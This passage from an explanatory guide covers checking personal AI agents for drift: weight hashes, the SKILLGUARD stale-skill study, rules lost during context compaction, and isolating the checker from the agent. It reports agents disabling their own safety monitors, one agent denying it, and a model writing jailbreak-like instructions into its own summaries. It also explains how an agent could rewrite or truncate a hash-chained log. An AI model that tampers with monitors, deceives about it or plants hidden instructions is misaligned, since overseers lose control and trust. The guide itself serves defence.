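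A baseline comparison would catch the replacement if the baseline includes a hash of the model's weights, which anyone who runs their own model can compute. If the baseline has only the model's name or file location, an agent could put new weights in the same place and pass the check. Dana and Ruth couldn't hash the weights of a model they rent from a provider, but their agents couldn't replace those weights either.

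A hash doesn't show what the training changed, so Irregular recommends controlling the agent's permission to modify the model and the process for evaluating and approving the result. For example, an owner could let the agent train a copy of the model but reserve the decision to deploy it.

### Skills that go stale

A skill can also stop working while still matching its baseline exactly, because the packages and services it relies on have changed. Watching for outside changes alone produces many false alarms. A new version of a package probably doesn't matter if the skill mentions the version number in a comment, but it may break the skill if the number appears in an installation command.

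Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built a system called SKILLGUARD around this distinction. It treats each assumption that a skill needs in order to work as a contract, and checks the contracts in four steps:

1. A pattern search finds mentions of things like web addresses, versions, packages and settings.
2. A language model adds assumptions that the search missed, and marks each item as operational or incidental.
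3. SKILLGUARD checks the operational items against known changes or live sources, such as package registries.
4. It reports any that no longer hold, along with the passage in the skill that contains them.

The team tested it on 281 pairs with a relevant change and 599 without one. Of the relevant changes, 107 came from real registries and changelogs, and a language model generated the rest. The table compares SKILLGUARD with three other approaches.

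| Method | Relevant changes found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for outdated packages | 11% | 10% |
| Check every address, version and setting mentioned | 30% | 40% |
| Extract contracts in a single pass | 45% | 0% |
| SKILLGUARD with its best model | 76% | 0% |

Every change SKILLGUARD reported was relevant (100% precision) with all five language models tested. It found between 24% and 76% of the relevant changes, depending on the model. The tests gave it the old and new value of each change, so it only had to decide whether the change affected the skill.

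SKILLGUARD's lack of false alarms in 599 unchanged cases is somewhat less impressive because 349 of them were identical copies or differed only in formatting. The other 250 were harder because a value had changed without affecting the skill. Even with no false alarms in those 250, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. False alarms are certainly possible, since in a separate check of 200 mentions, roughly one in ten of those that SKILLGUARD marked as operational were incidental.

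A study of 49 real skills was closer to ordinary use, because SKILLGUARD had to discover the changes itself. Reviewers had already determined that 22 of the skills were out of date. SKILLGUARD flagged 14 skills, including 12 of those 22, for a precision of 86%. It missed the other 10. Reviewers later decided that the remaining two flagged skills were also out of date, but Fan and colleagues kept 86% as their main result. With only 14 flags, that result is consistent with a true precision of about 60% to 96%.

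A warning from SKILLGUARD is worth investigating, but the lack of a warning is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed. With the best model, SKILLGUARD found every moved address and new version in the known-change tests, but only 60% to 67% of configuration changes, data format changes and features that suppliers were phasing out. Suppose the mailing service that Dana's agent uses changes a default, so that a new mailing goes to all subscribers instead of a test group. The address and the skill stay the same, and the skill runs without an error. SKILLGUARD could easily miss this change. Running the skill in a sandbox might reveal it, if the sandbox behaves like the real service.

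The warnings also help with repairs. A model told only that a skill was stale fixed it 10% of the time, compared with 60% when it received a plain description of the change and 78% when it received the failed contract. The difference between 60% and 78% was not statistically significant. SKILLGUARD repaired none of the three changes to login methods, which usually require new steps and not just a new value.

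Somebody has to approve the repair and update the baseline at the same time, or a strict reconciliation loop would restore the broken version.

### Rules that drop out of a long session

A rule in a file affects a model only if the model receives it. Each call to the model has a context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read at once. When a long session approaches that limit, compaction replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary.

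Most agent software resends the system prompt with every call, so rules placed there should survive compaction. A file that the agent opened during the session is more vulnerable because its text is part of the conversation. Bau Lab's OpenClaw agents open SOUL.md this way. After compaction, a limit in that file might remain in the agent's context only as a phrase in a summary, or not at all, while the file on disk still matches the baseline.

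A rule can also stay in the context but lose its influence as other text accumulates. In *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, Anand (2026) warns companies about both problems, using the example of an imagined agent that forgets a rule on day nine, but gives no measurements. Şenol's experiments suggest that repeating important information helps, since a correct summary at every turn kept accuracy from collapsing. The task was keeping track of a budget, however, so the result may not apply to obeying a rule.

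Missing rules and ignored rules require different checks. If the software saves the exact text of each model call, the owner can search it for the rule and find when it disappeared. If the rule is present but the agent breaks it, the owner can detect that only from the agent's actions. A paired test that starts each run in a new session could miss both problems, because the agent reads its files again and the conversation is still short. To catch them, a tester has to continue from a copy of a long session.

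Anand recommends periodically checking that the original constraints still hold during long tasks, and enforcing critical ones in software outside the model. Software enforcement is more dependable because it doesn't rely on what is in the model's context. If Ruth's mail tool requires her confirmation, it will do so even after the instruction to ask her has dropped out of the context.

Compaction can add instructions as well as lose them. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, in one training run of an unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries containing instructions like the jailbreaks people use to get around a model's rules. The model had written them itself, and at least one affected later behaviour. This happened during training, so it doesn't show how often agents do the same in ordinary use. Summaries are still worth saving, because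 comparing versions of SOUL.md or MEMORY.md won't reveal an instruction that exists only in a summary.

### Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach

Saved summaries, model names and weight hashes are useful only if the agent can't alter them. Suppose Ruth's agent and a nightly comparison with the baseline both run under her account on her laptop. The agent could edit the baseline, delete a line from the log or turn off the comparison. Even without a hostile goal, it might delete the old snapshots if Ruth asked it to free up disk space, because they were large and nothing seemed to use them.

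The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened systems monitoring them, that one agent denied doing so, and that OpenAI had not determined why.

The remedy is to give the agent and the checker separate accounts with separate credentials, preferably on separate machines. For Ruth, the arrangement might look like this:

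| Part | What the agent may do | What the checker may do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's files and settings | Read, and edit where Ruth allows it | Read and copy |
| Approved baseline | Nothing | Read; only Ruth can replace it |
| Log | Add entries | Read |
| The checker's program and schedule | Nothing | Run |
| Alarm | Nothing | Send a message to Ruth's phone |

The alarm shouldn't go to Ruth's email, because her agent can read that inbox and may be able to archive messages. The checker should also send a short message on days when it finds nothing, so that Ruth can tell a day without problems from a day when the checker wasn't running.

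Separate accounts protect the records only if the agent can't obtain the checker's credentials. They offer no protection if Ruth saves the checker's password in a file the agent can read, or stays logged in to the backup service in a browser the agent controls.

The log needs protection from later edits even though the agent can add to it. The simplest method is storage that accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. A hash chain can also reveal edits. Each entry gets a fingerprint calculated from its own text and the previous fingerprint:

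hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is a cryptographic hash function. If somebody changes entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. But an agent that can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the whole chain, or cut off the most recent entries and leave a valid shorter chain. The checker therefore has to copy the latest fingerprint and the number of entries somewhere the agent can't write. Changes the agent makes before the next copy can still go undetected, so frequent copies are better.

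Ruth can test the arrangement by adding a harmless grant that isn't in the baseline, such as permission to list an empty folder, and waiting for the alarm. This tests the whole path from the settings to her phone, but only for the kind of change she makes.

Even a log that nobody can alter may be incomplete. If the agent's own software writes the entries, it can omit an action, and the chain will still be valid because the missing entry was never part of it. Records made by other parties can fill some of these gaps. Ruth's mail provider keeps a list of sent messages, and her model provider may list which models she was billed for. But if the agent can delete sent mail, the mail provider's list is no longer independent.

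Separate credentials also don't let the checker inspect the provider's servers or the code behind somebody else's tool.
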